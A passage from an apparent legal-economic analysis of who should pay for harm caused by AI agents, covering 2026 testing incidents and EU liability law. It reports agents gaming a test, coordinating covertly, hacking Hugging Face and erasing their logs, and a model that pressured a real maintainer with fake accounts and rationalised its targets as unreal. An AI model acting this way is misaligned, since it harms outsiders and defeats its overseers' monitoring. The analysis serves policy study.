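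Suppose the user is strictly liable and can pay. Competition between manufacturers pushes the price down to the cost of production, x. The user's total cost is x for the product, y for care and p(x, y)d for expected damages, which equals the total cost to society. The user therefore takes the right amount of care and wants a product with the right safety features. People also buy the product only if it is worth its full cost, including the expected harm. Making the manufacturer liable would not improve any of these decisions.

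The answer changes if the user is judgment-proof, with assets w less than d. Such a user takes too little care and uses the product too much, as in Shavell's model, and also chooses a cheaper, more dangerous product. Hay and Spier show that the best strict liability rule makes the user pay w and the manufacturer pay the rest, d − w, which they call residual-manufacturer liability. The manufacturer adds its expected payment to the price, so the product's safety features are as good as they can be given how careful users are, and people no longer buy too many. Users are still too careless, because they risk only w once they have bought the product.

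Suppose a product has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing 100,000 of harm, and its user owns 10,000. A safety feature that costs 300 would halve the risk, saving 500 in expected harm. If only the user is liable, the feature saves the user just 50, so nobody will buy it. If the manufacturer has to pay the other 90,000, the feature also saves the manufacturer 450 and is worth including.

A footnote in the paper extends the result to rich users who are unlikely to be held responsible. MJ Rathbun's operator is in a similar position. Suppose a false post does $40,000 of damage, and only one victim in twenty can identify the operator and sue successfully. The operator expects to pay $2,000, so would not spend $3,000 worth of time on supervision even if it were certain to prevent the post.

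Residual liability can drive away harmless users when some users are more dangerous than others, as Hay and Spier show with a product that costs $10 to make. Of every 100 customers, 99 are harmless and value the product at $12.99. The other causes $300 of harm, has no assets and values the product at $310.01. All 100 should have it, since each values it at slightly more than its cost including any harm. If the manufacturer is liable but can't tell the customers apart, it has to charge $13 to cover the average harm. The 99 harmless customers then stop buying, the price rises to $310, and only the dangerous customer still buys. The total gain for society falls from $296.02 to one cent.

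### A manufacturer without a price

Hay and Spier's rule works through the product's price, but OpenClaw is free. If the foundation had to cover whatever its users could not pay, its donors would bear the cost, and users would have no more reason to limit what their agents do. The foundation might also be unable to pay for a large loss. If it closed, anyone could still distribute the program under the MIT licence.

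Liability could still improve the program's default settings. For instance, the foundation could make agents ask before publishing anything about a named person. This would take little work, and many users never change a default. A negligence rule would be enough to encourage such a change without making the foundation pay in full for every accident. But an operator who wants an agent that doesn't ask could switch the setting off.

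The model provider fits the theory better, because it charges a price and may be able to pay large damages. However, its price per token doesn't reflect the risk, which creates the same problem as in the $10 example. Users can also switch to a downloaded model. Suppose an agent costs $20 a month to run on a commercial model and $22 on a downloaded one, including the extra trouble. If liability adds $5 to the provider's price, the user saves $3 by switching. The strangers are no safer, and the provider can no longer monitor the agent or cut it off.

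The theory fits best where a company sells a product built on OpenClaw. Microsoft has announced Scout, a set of always-on agents for businesses. The agents use OpenClaw's technology and have their own identities and security controls. Microsoft can include the cost of liability in its price, and a victim can find both Microsoft and its customer. But as liability adds more to the price, OpenClaw itself, which is free, becomes more attractive to people who don't want to be found.

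Shambaugh wants rules that make operators liable and agents traceable to their owners, with duties for the platforms on which agents act. In the example of the false post, raising the chance of identification from one in twenty to one in two would raise the operator's expected payment from 2,000 to 20,000, making it well worth spending 3,000 on supervision. GitHub could require automated accounts to register a responsible person, though an operator could still pass an agent off as a human. Registration would also do little to deter judgment-proof operators. Hay and Spier consider making such users buy insurance. This would add the average harm to the cost of using the product, but would not by itself make anyone build a safer one.

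## Agents that harmed outsiders during testing

A person harmed by an OpenClaw agent may never find its operator, and the operator may be too poor to pay. A large AI company is easier to find and has more money, but it also runs agents before it has any customers for them, to test what its models can do. In July 2026, two tests of this kind led agents to attack outsiders. OpenAI ran one on its own models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran the other on several companies' models, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst.

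| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decider | OpenAI | AISI |
| Risk controllers | OpenAI; Hugging Face for its own systems | AISI for the test environment; Anthropic for the model's training; the project's maintainer, who reviewed new code |
| Main beneficiary | OpenAI | The public and Anthropic, which both learn about the model's dangers |
| Target | Hugging Face | A real open-source software project |
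| Known effects | Agents reached customer datasets, internal credentials and a database | The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no real-world harm |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on a very difficult test of hacking ability, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later investigated with the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

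The attack grew out of the agents' cheating on the test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. Some agents gave orders to others, and one that was running out of computing budget handed its work to a successor.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents reached internal credentials, a database and five customer datasets that seemed related to test material. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to the software it had shipped to users.

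On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose agent was responsible. Five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew by then. According to Reuters' sources, cited in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, the company learned what had happened only after Hugging Face had contained the attack. OpenAI said its security team discovered the unusual activity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI noticed its agents misbehaving but didn't know where they had gone.

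### Why holding all three roles was not enough

OpenAI chose to run the test, controlled the environment and stood to gain from the results, so it held all three roles, as the self-employed courier does. But a company that holds all three roles can still leave an outsider with the loss. The courier is careful partly because a court will make them pay for a pedestrian's injuries.

Suppose a company has seen its agents misbehave and could pause the test for repairs at a cost of 500,000. If it continues, there is a 10% chance of an attack that costs an outsider 20 million and the company 3 million in lost reputation. The company's own expected loss is 300,000, so it continues. If it also had to compensate the outsider, its expected loss would be 2.3 million, and it would pause.

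Weak incentives can't be the whole explanation, though, because the agents also harmed OpenAI, which gave the company good reasons of its own to stop them. They cheated on its test and hacked its internal systems, and some tried to delete or alter records of their actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July.

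Fortune (2026) reports that after an internal security incident on 4 July, OpenAI took away the agents' ability to post messages. The agents found another way to leave messages for each other, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July.

OpenAI therefore seems to have underestimated the danger. In the example above, a company that put the chance of an attack at one in a hundred would expect to lose only 230,000 even if it had to pay for all the harm, so it would continue the test. Liability would give the company a reason to study the risk more closely, but its estimate might still be wrong.

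In a negligence case, OpenAI could argue that the agents escaped through a flaw nobody had known about. Hugging Face could reply that OpenAI already knew from the earlier warnings that its agents were getting around restrictions, so it could foresee this type of harm even if it could not foresee that flaw. Hugging Face's argument is stronger than the same argument would be for the agent that booked fitness classes, because these agents were taking a hacking test.

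In a negligence case, a court could easily ask why OpenAI had not isolated the agents better. It would be less likely to examine the size of the test, because it would have more trouble deciding whether a useful test needed tens of thousands of agents. Running more agents raises the activity level, and the risk may grow faster than the number of agents if they can help one another.

OpenAI responded with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional security safeguards. Researchers doubt that such controls will be enough as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

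### Visits to government websites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with government websites in unexpected ways. They had used public information from the Census Bureau and two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials or changed any SEC data.

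On the same day, the research lab Transluce announced that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Transluce also found suspicious activity on other federal and state websites, but couldn't clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. OpenAI had not known about the government incidents when they happened, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been slower to disclose incidents than it would have liked.

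These visits did little damage, but they show that a victim may be unable to identify even a very large company's agents. If the agents leave no sign of where they came from and the company doesn't announce what they did, the company has as little reason to fear a lawsuit as MJ Rathbun's operator does. OpenAI published a great deal about the Hugging Face attack, but Platformer points out that no law required it to give that much detail.

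### A public body tests Anthropic's model

AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard hacking exercise in which the model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI turned on internet access and turned off the model's cyber safeguards to see everything the model could do. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

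Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Across all the models, AISI counted 19 such actions in 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. So AISI's choices made the attacks possible, but how often they happened also depended heavily on the model.

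AISI could have kept the agents off the internet, watched them as they worked or told them to leave outsiders alone. It had not told them to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The Record reports that AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, though it had not expected anything so severe. In its October report, AISI (2026) says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

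AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. It also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour and was adding real-time monitoring and more precise network controls, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

In its October report, Anthropic notes that AISI had enabled internet access and that the safeguards were off, but it does not blame the test alone. It called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and had earlier acknowledged that both security controls and the model's behaviour had failed. It paused some cyber tests by outside organisations and tightened its containment and monitoring.

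AISI could have prevented this attack most easily, because it could have cut off the agent's internet access without retraining anything. But that would protect outsiders only during AISI's tests. An agent in ordinary use usually needs the internet, and Anthropic's training affects what the agent does there. AISI emphasised that its test did not reflect how customers use Mythos 5. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic supplies the model to selected customers for defensive security work without the safety filters it builds into Fable 5, its more widely available model.

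### Would a clear instruction have helped?

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI investigated whether Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. They replayed the incident in a simulation. During a long task, a model's earlier work is periodically condensed into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers stopped the replay just before the model submitted the malicious code and added to its summary evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

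After about four such additions, Mythos 5 would usually say when asked that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. But when the researchers let it carry on with the task instead of asking, it attacked in every run, even with 16 additions.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. A court applying the Hand formula would probably expect a tester to include such an instruction, since it takes almost no effort to add. But a 12 per cent failure rate is far too high for the tester to rely on the instruction alone. The rate might be lower if the instruction came directly from the user, as it normally would.

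Six of the seven models in this experiment, including models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, often attacked even though they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. A business that checks an agent by asking it what is harmful may therefore learn little about what the agent will do during a long task.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that its targets were not real. It often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and warn that it can mislead monitors that read a model's reasoning. They say it would probably have caused Anthropic's own monitor to miss the model's behaviour in one of the company's earlier incidents.

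### Safer tests and what they can reveal

Newer models have done better. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. In AISI's replays, the new Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they have become more aware of being tested.

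Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that such awareness explains part of the improvement in Opus 5.5. If so, strangers are less safe than the results suggest, and a court that relied on them might give Anthropic too much credit for its care.

Giving an agent internet access makes a test more realistic, but it puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. AISI avoided this risk by testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in a fully simulated environment, where the model could not reach anybody. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more unsanctioned attacks by Astra than by two earlier OpenAI models. But when AISI later replayed the July incident, it had to leave Astra out of the comparison because the model too often recognised that it was in a simulation.

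Liability would affect AISI differently from OpenAI. The benefits of AISI's tests go mostly to the public, and taxpayers would cover any damages. If AISI had to pay for every loss, it might stop running tests that are worth more to society than the harm they cause, much as full liability could deter a developer from releasing a useful open-weight model. A negligence rule would avoid this and still give AISI a reason to contain its tests.

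The model provider can also respond by withholding its model. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. That removed any risk from AISI's pre-release testing, but also left the public without an independent test when the results could most easily have changed the release.

### Other disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's own tests had a different division of roles. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it later found a fourth from January. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the partner's environment was connected to it by mistake, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

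Anthropic was the decider and trained the models, while its partner could have prevented the incidents most easily by checking the connection. A contract between them might let Anthropic recover some of its losses from the partner. The owners of the affected systems had no contract with either of them covering the test.

A company's knowledge of such incidents depends heavily on its own efforts to find them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the fourth incident, which the company found while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

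Meta may have had a similar accident. AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra cites a 5 August story in which Reuters reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

### The White House demands reports and repairs

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The government took a firmer line on 9 October, after Anthropic told it about another set of incidents. One of the company's models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing, but the department had processed none of them. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

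The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by demanding that all AI companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair any harm and introduce safeguards against a repeat. The task force called this process "not optional", but did not explain what would happen to a company that ignored it. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full text of the demand.

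Without a penalty for concealment, the duty to repair harm can discourage a company from reporting it. If an incident costs a stranger 1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of being traced to the company, the company would pay 1 million by reporting it but only 100,000 on average by staying silent. To make silence equally expensive, the government would have to add a penalty of 9 million whenever it discovered a cover-up. It would also have to require the company to search its records, since otherwise the company could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

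The demand covers incidents involving a company's models, whoever was using them. Read literally, it would make Anthropic repair harm from a test that AISI had designed and run. That would encourage Anthropic to train safer models and choose its testers carefully. But it would give a tester less reason to be careful, unless Anthropic could recover the cost from the tester or refuse to work with it again.

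The statement also doesn't settle who is legally liable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks want to rely on existing liability law, but legal experts doubt that it is strong enough (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Few precedents establish how careful AI companies must be, or how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and its user.

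### What the victims received

OpenAI worked with Hugging Face to investigate the attack, and says it notifies other organisations when it finds that their systems may have been affected. Anthropic notified the owners of the systems involved in its four hacking incidents. The White House task force told Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to those affected by the incidents it disclosed in October. It is unclear whether any victims received money.

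Hugging Face would probably have a stronger claim against OpenAI for negligence than under the federal hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity. That law requires intentional access, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Product liability would also fit poorly, since one of the models in the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI had not put on the market.

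A lawsuit would rarely be worthwhile for victims with small losses, such as the maintainer in AISI's test, because a lawyer would cost far more than a few lost hours of work.

A victim that holds other people's data may be held responsible for the attack. In November the task force recommended that regulators give companies at least 12 months of flexibility if they voluntarily report security weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This could spare a company in Hugging Face's position a penalty for failing to stop an AI attack, and would make reporting one less risky. The company would still need to recover its losses from whoever ran the agents.

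## European law from operator liability to product liability

In 2019 and 2020, European experts and lawmakers considered making businesses that operate AI systems liable for the harm those systems cause. The law that lawmakers eventually passed instead makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective software, and applies to new products from 9 December 2026. It does not cover many of the losses that agents are likely to cause.

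### The operator and the car keeper

The idea came from the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group that the European Commission had set up. Its 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, defined an operator as the person who controls the risk of running a technology and benefits from running it. A system can have two operators. The frontend operator mainly decides on the system's use and benefits from it. The backend operator continuously defines the system's features and provides essential support. For the booking agent, the travel agency would be the frontend operator, and the platform or the model provider would be the backend operator.

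The group was adapting the law on cars. Many European countries make a car's keeper pay for accidents even when not at fault. The experts debated whether this would still make sense for self-driving cars. Faulty technology would cause most accidents, which suggested that the producer was the cheapest cost avoider. But the keeper would still decide when, where and why the car was used, and would benefit from the trip. If the producer had to insure the car, the keeper would still pay the premium through the car's price.

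In the group's example, someone who owns a self-driving car and decides whether to take it shopping is the frontend operator. The company that supplies its navigation, maps and software updates is the backend operator. Strict liability would fall on whichever had more control over the risk. This would often be the owner, but as cars become more autonomous, updating the software may affect the risk more than starting the car does. The group did not use benefit to choose between the two operators because benefit is often hard to measure. For example, a backend operator might earn money from a subscription, usage or the data the car collects.

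Like any rule that assigns liability by control alone, this one would give the operator with less control no direct reason to reduce the risk. Before suing, victims would also need to know which operator had more control. The experts therefore wanted legislators to specify in advance which operator is liable, for instance by making the company that registers a self-driving car liable for it.

However, they reserved strict liability mainly for machines that move in public spaces and can cause significant harm, such as vehicles and drones, so they would not have applied it to a booking agent. A business that used AI to do an employee's job would be responsible for it in the same way as for the employee. Courts would judge the AI's performance by human standards at first. Once AI did the job better than people, courts would compare it with other AI the business could have used.

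### The European Parliament's proposal

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) turned these ideas into a draft regulation, and compared the operator to the owner of a car. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, even if they had been careful or the system had acted autonomously. A system was high-risk if it could cause significant harm in a way that was random and went beyond what people could reasonably expect. The Commission would keep a complete list of such systems and review it at least every six months.

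The operator of any other system would be liable unless it could prove it was not at fault. It could do this by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed every available update. These requirements would have given the travel agency a fairly clear list of precautions.

The expert group would have held one operator liable, but the draft made operators jointly and severally liable. A victim could recover the whole loss from any operator, and the operators would then divide it according to their degree of control. Suppose a platform with 70 per cent of the control and an agency with 30 per cent cause a loss of €900,000. If the platform pays the victim, it can claim €270,000 from the agency. If the agency has only €50,000, the platform bears the remaining €220,000. The platform therefore has a reason to check which businesses it supplies.

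For high-risk systems, the Parliament also required insurance and capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or serious non-physical harm that led to economic loss. Each cap applied to the combined compensation for everyone harmed in the same incident. If ten people each had injury claims of €500,000, each would receive €200,000.

Such a cap makes insurance cheaper but weakens the incentive to prevent large accidents. If that incident had a 1% chance of happening, halving the chance would reduce expected harm by €25,000 but reduce the operator's expected liability by only €10,000.

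### Why operator liability did not become law

The European Parliament adopted the proposal by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. But only the Commission can normally propose EU legislation, so the vote was a request. In 2022 the Commission responded with two proposals of its own, a new Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused harm, but it would not have made operators strictly liable.

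The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules.

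Jahangir (2026) observes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have made testing a larger part of this debate. Operator liability fits incidents like the Hugging Face attack well, because a company can operate a model before putting it on the market.

### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act sets out which precautions firms must take but gives victims no right to sue, so it does not replace liability. It divides duties among the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of the finished system and the deployer. In the booking example, the platform would usually be the system provider.

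Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI intended for one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or recruitment. The provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure. The provider must also register the system and report serious incidents. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Some deployers must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

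The EU has delayed the high-risk rules. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It also becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, a travel agency that used a general office agent to rank job applicants could take on all the duties of a provider. (A firm that modifies a general-purpose model faces a separate test, based on computing power.)

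When a firm changes a system's purpose in this way, a 2026 amendment requires the original provider to give it technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. But the provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The travel agency would then have a provider's duties without the information needed to carry them out, which should discourage it from using the agent to rank applicants.

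A disclaimer is less effective at keeping the original provider's system from being classified as high-risk. Under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system whose terms exclude high-risk uses can still be high-risk if its other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

### Who pays under the Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, did agree on the other proposal, which became *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones.

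Member states have until 9 December to put the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Austria will almost certainly be late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that consultation on the Austrian draft had ended on 12 November but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A directive generally creates no duties for private firms until a state passes its own law, so Austrian victims may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

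A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or presents themselves as its manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it. A travel agency that sells an AI agent under its own brand could therefore become the agent's manufacturer, even if it wrote none of the code. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the product's importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are liable too.

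The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. Components include software and connected digital services, so a language model inside an agent would probably count as one. The maker of the finished product is responsible for every component it chose to build in or connect. This largely addresses the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' warning that firms might split a product into separate parts to hide who caused the harm.

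A fine-tuner can become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying the result. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. If they don't, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create, change or increase a hazard. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples could meet this test if it caused emergent misalignment, even though it would use far less computing power than the AI Act's threshold.

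The fine-tuner can defend itself by proving that the defect was in a part it did not affect. That would be difficult when narrow training has had broad effects. If the fine-tuner used the provider's own service, the provider may also remain liable, because a manufacturer that authorises a modification legally keeps control.

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its recitals, the opening paragraphs that give its reasoning, a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. OpenClaw's foundation would therefore probably owe nothing, but Microsoft could be liable for a defect in the OpenClaw technology it uses in Scout.

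| | 2019 expert report | Parliament's 2020 proposal | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The operator with more control | All operators, jointly and severally | Manufacturers of the product and of defective components, jointly and severally |
| When they pay without fault | Harm from technology that is dangerous in public spaces | Harm from a listed high-risk system | Harm from a defective product |
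| Limit on compensation | Left to legislators | €2 million or €1 million per incident | None |
| Legal status | Recommendation | Request to the Commission | States must apply it from 9 December 2026 |

The defect requirement makes a large difference to activity levels. Suppose a shop gains €3,000 a year from a delivery robot that is as safe as the public can expect but still causes injuries with an expected cost of €5,000 a year. If the shop were strictly liable as an operator, it would give up the robot. Under the Directive, the manufacturer owes nothing because the robot has no defect, and the shop keeps using it unless another law makes it pay.

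### Proving a defect and dividing the bill

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning alone does not make a dangerous product safe. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Under these rules, Company Y in the Singapore example of the agent that booked a fitness class could not rely on its warning that the agent might act unexpectedly.

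The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the manufacturer usually has most of the evidence. Once the victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Breaking the AI Act's high-risk rules can trigger this presumption, so the delay to those rules also delays some help for victims.

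In technically complex cases, a victim may need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the harm. According to the recitals published by the Council of the European Union, someone suing over an AI system can qualify for this lower burden of proof without explaining how the system works. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

Manufacturers of ordinary goods can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. This defence doesn't work for defects caused by software updates under the manufacturer's control, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A model provider that changes its model every month therefore remains liable for defects those changes cause.

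A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Emergent misalignment might have qualified for this defence in 2024 but probably would not today. The expert group had wanted to abolish the defence for digital technology, but the Directive keeps it and lets member states remove it for specific types of product.

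If an attacker exploits a defect in an agent, for instance through prompt injection, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. A court may reduce the amount if the victim was careless, for example by not installing a safety update.

When several firms are liable, the victim can recover the whole loss from any of them. The firm that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law. Neither a contract nor national law can limit what the victim is entitled to. The Directive does allow the manufacturer of the finished product to agree with a small software firm not to seek contributions from it.

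### Losses and claimants left out

Only human beings can claim under the Directive, but they need not be customers. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except for the defective product itself and property used only for work. It covers destroyed or corrupted data only if the victim does not use the data for work at all.

The Directive does not cover financial loss on its own, discrimination or breaches of privacy. Jake Moffatt could not have used it to recover the bereavement discount from Air Canada, and Derek Mobley could not have used it against Workday. A hotel guest whose room an agent cancelled could not claim the price of another room. The people whose emails leaked in the OpenClaw experiment would have to rely on data protection law.

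ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the Directive makes firms pay for harm to people but not for lost money. Banks can therefore still leave customers with the financial losses that agents cause, and *Agents IA* reports that JPMorgan does this with its AI agent.

One reason for these limits is that a single faulty agent could cause small financial losses to millions of people, and the European Parliament and Council excluded data used for work partly to avoid too many lawsuits. Another is that businesses can protect themselves by contract more easily than consumers can. But neither reason justifies leaving out a small business harmed by a stranger's agent, because the business has no contract with anyone in the chain.

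### A consumer's lost photographs

Nora, a teacher in Lyon, subscribes to an agent that organises the files on her computer. A French software firm sells it under its own name and uses a language model from an American provider. Both products came onto the market in 2027. Nora asks the agent to remove duplicate photographs, but it also deletes the originals. She has no backup, and a specialist charges €1,500 to recover them.

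The Directive covers the €1,500 because Nora's family photographs have nothing to do with her work. If she had kept a free backup, she might have had no financial loss to claim. She can claim for distress only if French law allows it. If the agent had also deleted her lesson plans, the Directive would not cover the cost of recovering them.

Nora can sue the software firm as the manufacturer of the agent. She could ask the court to presume a defect, because deleting originals when told to remove duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction. The software firm cannot avoid liability by blaming the model, since it chose to build that model into its product.

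Nora can also sue the model provider if a defect in the model made the agent defective. Only the software firm would pay if the provider proved that the fault was in how the firm designed the agent, for instance by letting it delete files permanently without asking. If both firms are liable, she can recover the full €1,500 from either, and the firms can settle their shares between themselves.

Suppose a faulty model update does the same to 6,000 customers, at a total cost of €9 million. The software firm has only €2 million, and it paid the provider €300,000 in fees over the past year. Depending on national law, a contractual cap equal to a year's fees might limit what the firm can recover from the provider, but it does not limit the customers' claims. They can recover the other €7 million directly from the provider, which therefore has a much stronger reason to test its updates than the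 contract alone would give it.

### The same failure at a business

If the agent deletes a design studio's files instead, the studio might lose €200,000 in work and sales. If the studio is a company, it cannot claim under the Directive at all. A self-employed designer, as an individual, could claim for some losses, but not for these files, because they were for work.

| | Nora's photographs | The studio's files |
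|---|---|---|
| Claim under the Directive | Yes | No |
| Claim against the software firm | Strict liability for a defect | Mainly under the contract |
| Claim against the model provider | Strict liability if the model was defective | Perhaps negligence, under national law |
| Help with evidence | The Directive's disclosure rules and presumptions | Ordinary national rules |
| Effect of a cap in the software firm's contract | None | May reduce the claim to the fees the studio paid |

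The larger loss gives the two firms less reason to be careful. Suppose the software firm has 10,000 consumers and 1,000 businesses as customers, and each customer has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of losing their files. The expected losses are €15,000 a year for the consumers and €200,000 for the businesses. A fix that costs €50,000 and halves the risk would save customers €107,500 a year, but it would reduce claims under the Directive by only €7,500. Capped contract claims would add very little to that reduction.

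The Parliament's 2020 proposal would not have helped the studio much either, because the studio was itself an operator of the agent. It would have done more for a business harmed by somebody else's agent. That business could have claimed for damage to its property, and the operator would have had to prove it was not at fault.

### Criticism of the AI Act and a reply

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the AI Act suits agents badly because it sets duties according to a system's intended use, before the system is used. An agent's risks also depend on the tools and permissions it receives later. If a deployer connects an office agent to the company's bank account, the danger grows, but the duties under the Act may stay the same. Intended use can also be hard to classify. In a study the paper cites, experts could not clearly classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI.

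It also describes a "many-hands problem", in which no firm has a complete view of an agent's risks or full responsibility for them. Deployers may have to oversee an agent without the technical means to monitor or override it. The companies that make the tools an agent uses are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act leaves their cooperation largely to contracts.

Regulators cannot easily make up for these gaps either. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025 to cover all its work. METR, which focuses on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models, had 30 staff and offered much higher salaries.

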